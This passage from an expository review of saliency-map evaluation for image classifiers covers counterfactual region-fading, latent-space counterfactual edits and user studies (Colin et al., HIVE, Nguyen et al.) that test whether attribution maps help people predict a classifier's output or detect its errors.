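2. Choose the change to the region, such as fading a black face mask into red plumage, and make versions of the picture at several strengths from unchanged to fully changed. Keep everything else the same.
3. Run the classifier on every version and plot the score against the strength.
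4. Repeat with a different filling, and again with other important regions hidden. If the curve changes, report the range of results.
5. Repeat on other pictures before drawing a conclusion about the classifier in general.

In the bird example, fading the mask activation from 3 to 1.5 to 0 reduces the gap between the logits from 2.25 to 1.125 to 0. This change is linear, so measuring the two ends would have been enough, but for model 2 that would have missed the rise in between.

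The second step is the hardest for photographs. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) explain that blindly editing pixels rarely produces a meaningful change, and that a gradient search may find an edit that changes the prediction but is too faint to see. Penalising the number of altered pixels doesn't solve this, and it also rules out simple changes that affect the whole picture, such as different lighting.

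Their method edits a compressed description of the picture instead. An encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers z, and a generator G turns z back into a picture. The method then repeatedly adjusts z in the direction that raises the score f:

z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

where the gradient is with respect to z and η is the size of the step. It stops when the score passes a target. In one case, a network had misread a handwritten 6 as a 0. The series of generated digits shows the stroke at the top left growing longer until the network reads a 6.

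Such a series shows both what changed and the effect of the change, which a heat map cannot do. But the method determines the change and may alter several parts of the picture together, so the series shows what would change the score, not what would happen if a particular region changed. Because the generator reproduces the original only approximately, the reconstructed picture is the fair baseline for comparing scores.

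### Can people predict the classifier's output?

An ideal reader can fail to predict the model's behaviour because the map lacks information. Real readers can also fail to use the map's information, or succeed by using knowledge of the world that isn't in the map. None of the main user studies asks people to predict what would happen to the score if a region changed. The closest asks them to predict a classifier's output for new pictures.

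Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw five pictures with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, contribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures without maps, since a map could give away the answer. They did this three times. Each group had about 30 people and saw only one type of map, except for one group that saw none. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas made without the classifier.

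Each of the three tasks had two categories. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused, and half of the pictures were ones it had misclassified. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tasks.

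| Maps seen during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control, made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

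Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions on the husky task, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task. The control maps gave no clear benefit on any task, so the gains probably came from information about the classifier and not just from having something extra to look at.

The husky result makes sense because the classifier's rule was about the background, and maps are good at showing location. It also makes sense that Grad-CAM did best there, since a coarse map is enough to separate an animal from snow. On the leaves, where the useful details were features such as veins and edges, the plain gradient did at least as well.

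To find out why maps failed on the foxes, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. Maps helped less when these regions were more similar. The researchers attribute this to the maps' lack of visual content, since a map can direct people to a fox's ears without showing whether it matters that they are pointed. This is plausible, but there were only three tasks, so the correlation is largely a comparison of the fox task with the other two. The fox task also differed in containing unusually many of the classifier's mistakes.

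Higher scores on a deletion test were not associated with greater usefulness and, if anything, were associated with less. The deletion test may still be a good test of faithfulness, because a map can be accurate about the classifier yet too intricate for someone to learn a rule from five examples.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) gave people an easier version of the task and let them keep the maps. Participants saw one picture with four maps, each for a different category, and had to pick the category that the classifier had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the category names so that participants could not just name the object. Each of the project's 19 studies had 50 participants.

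| Map | Pictures | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet | Birds | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The BagNet rows show that people can fail to predict a classifier's output even from maps that fully determine it. BagNet collects evidence from small patches, adds up each category's map and predicts the category with the highest total. A reader who could add up the four maps exactly would therefore predict its choice every time. People had to judge by eye which map was reddest overall, and on the birds that the classifier got wrong, they did little better than guessing.

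### Can people tell when the classifier is wrong?

Many people instead want a map to help them decide whether to trust a prediction. In another part of HIVE, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Participants could therefore somewhat distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, but they tended to believe any prediction shown with a map.

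When participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of a bird and had to choose the correct species, they succeeded 71.2% of the time if the classifier had been right and 26.4% if it had been wrong. The maps were almost useless in the cases where a user would most need help. This is to be expected, because a faithful map shows what the classifier used, and what a mistaken classifier used need not look wrong.

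*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied the same decision with category names visible. In the main study, 320 people saw a picture with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted category. One group saw a salient-object map, in which a separate network marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier's decision. About a third of the pictures contained small, deliberate alterations that made the classifier fail.

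| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence. The similar training pictures helped most on ImageNet but made people do worse on the full set of dogs, perhaps because people who don't know the breeds cannot see what distinguishes them.

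Maps look more useful if one leaves out the altered pictures and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, a confidence threshold then accepted or rejected labels correctly 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and people who also saw a map reached up to 88.77%. But the salient-object map produced a similar gain, so the maps may have helped people find the object and use their own knowledge of it, without giving them any information about the classifier.

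This fits with the different result for the control maps in Colin and colleagues' study. A map that highlights the bird helps people judge whether a picture shows a lorikeet, even if the map doesn't depend on the classifier, but predicting a classifier that relies on snow requires a map that does. The machine-teaching experiment with warblers involves the first kind of task, judging what a picture shows.

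Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar training pictures were right 76.67% of the time. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

A map's overlap with marked objects was also a poor predictor of its usefulness. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three measures of overlap had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy, and in the other cases the correlations were close to zero.

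### Ratings and recent studies

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) test methods and metrics in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, and argue that maps provide too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationships between its categories and the effects of modifying a picture. A "false sense" of explanation is also a claim about people, and the best evidence for it comes from HIVE, in which participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 after learning how well they had done.

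This makes ratings a doubtful way to evaluate maps, although researchers still use them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience each rated 60 gradient maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people find clear, but a map of a wrong prediction can also be clear and convincing.

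Other recent studies give people tasks that are not about how a classifier responds to change. In *SketchXplain* (2026), ten people without clinical training thought aloud while using heat maps, sketches and other displays to identify skin features and cases of melanoma. Thinking aloud is a sensible way to find out what people notice, but the sample is too small to establish which display works best.

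*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested whether 200 people could tell which kind of object a map was for without seeing the text prompt used to make it. Every picture contained at least two kinds of object. A good result would show that the map marks where the right object is.

A direct test of prediction would be simple to run. Participants would see a picture and its map, then predict whether fading a marked region would raise the classifier's score, lower it or leave it about the same. Running the classifier on the faded picture would give the right answer, so nobody would have to decide in advance what a good map looks like.
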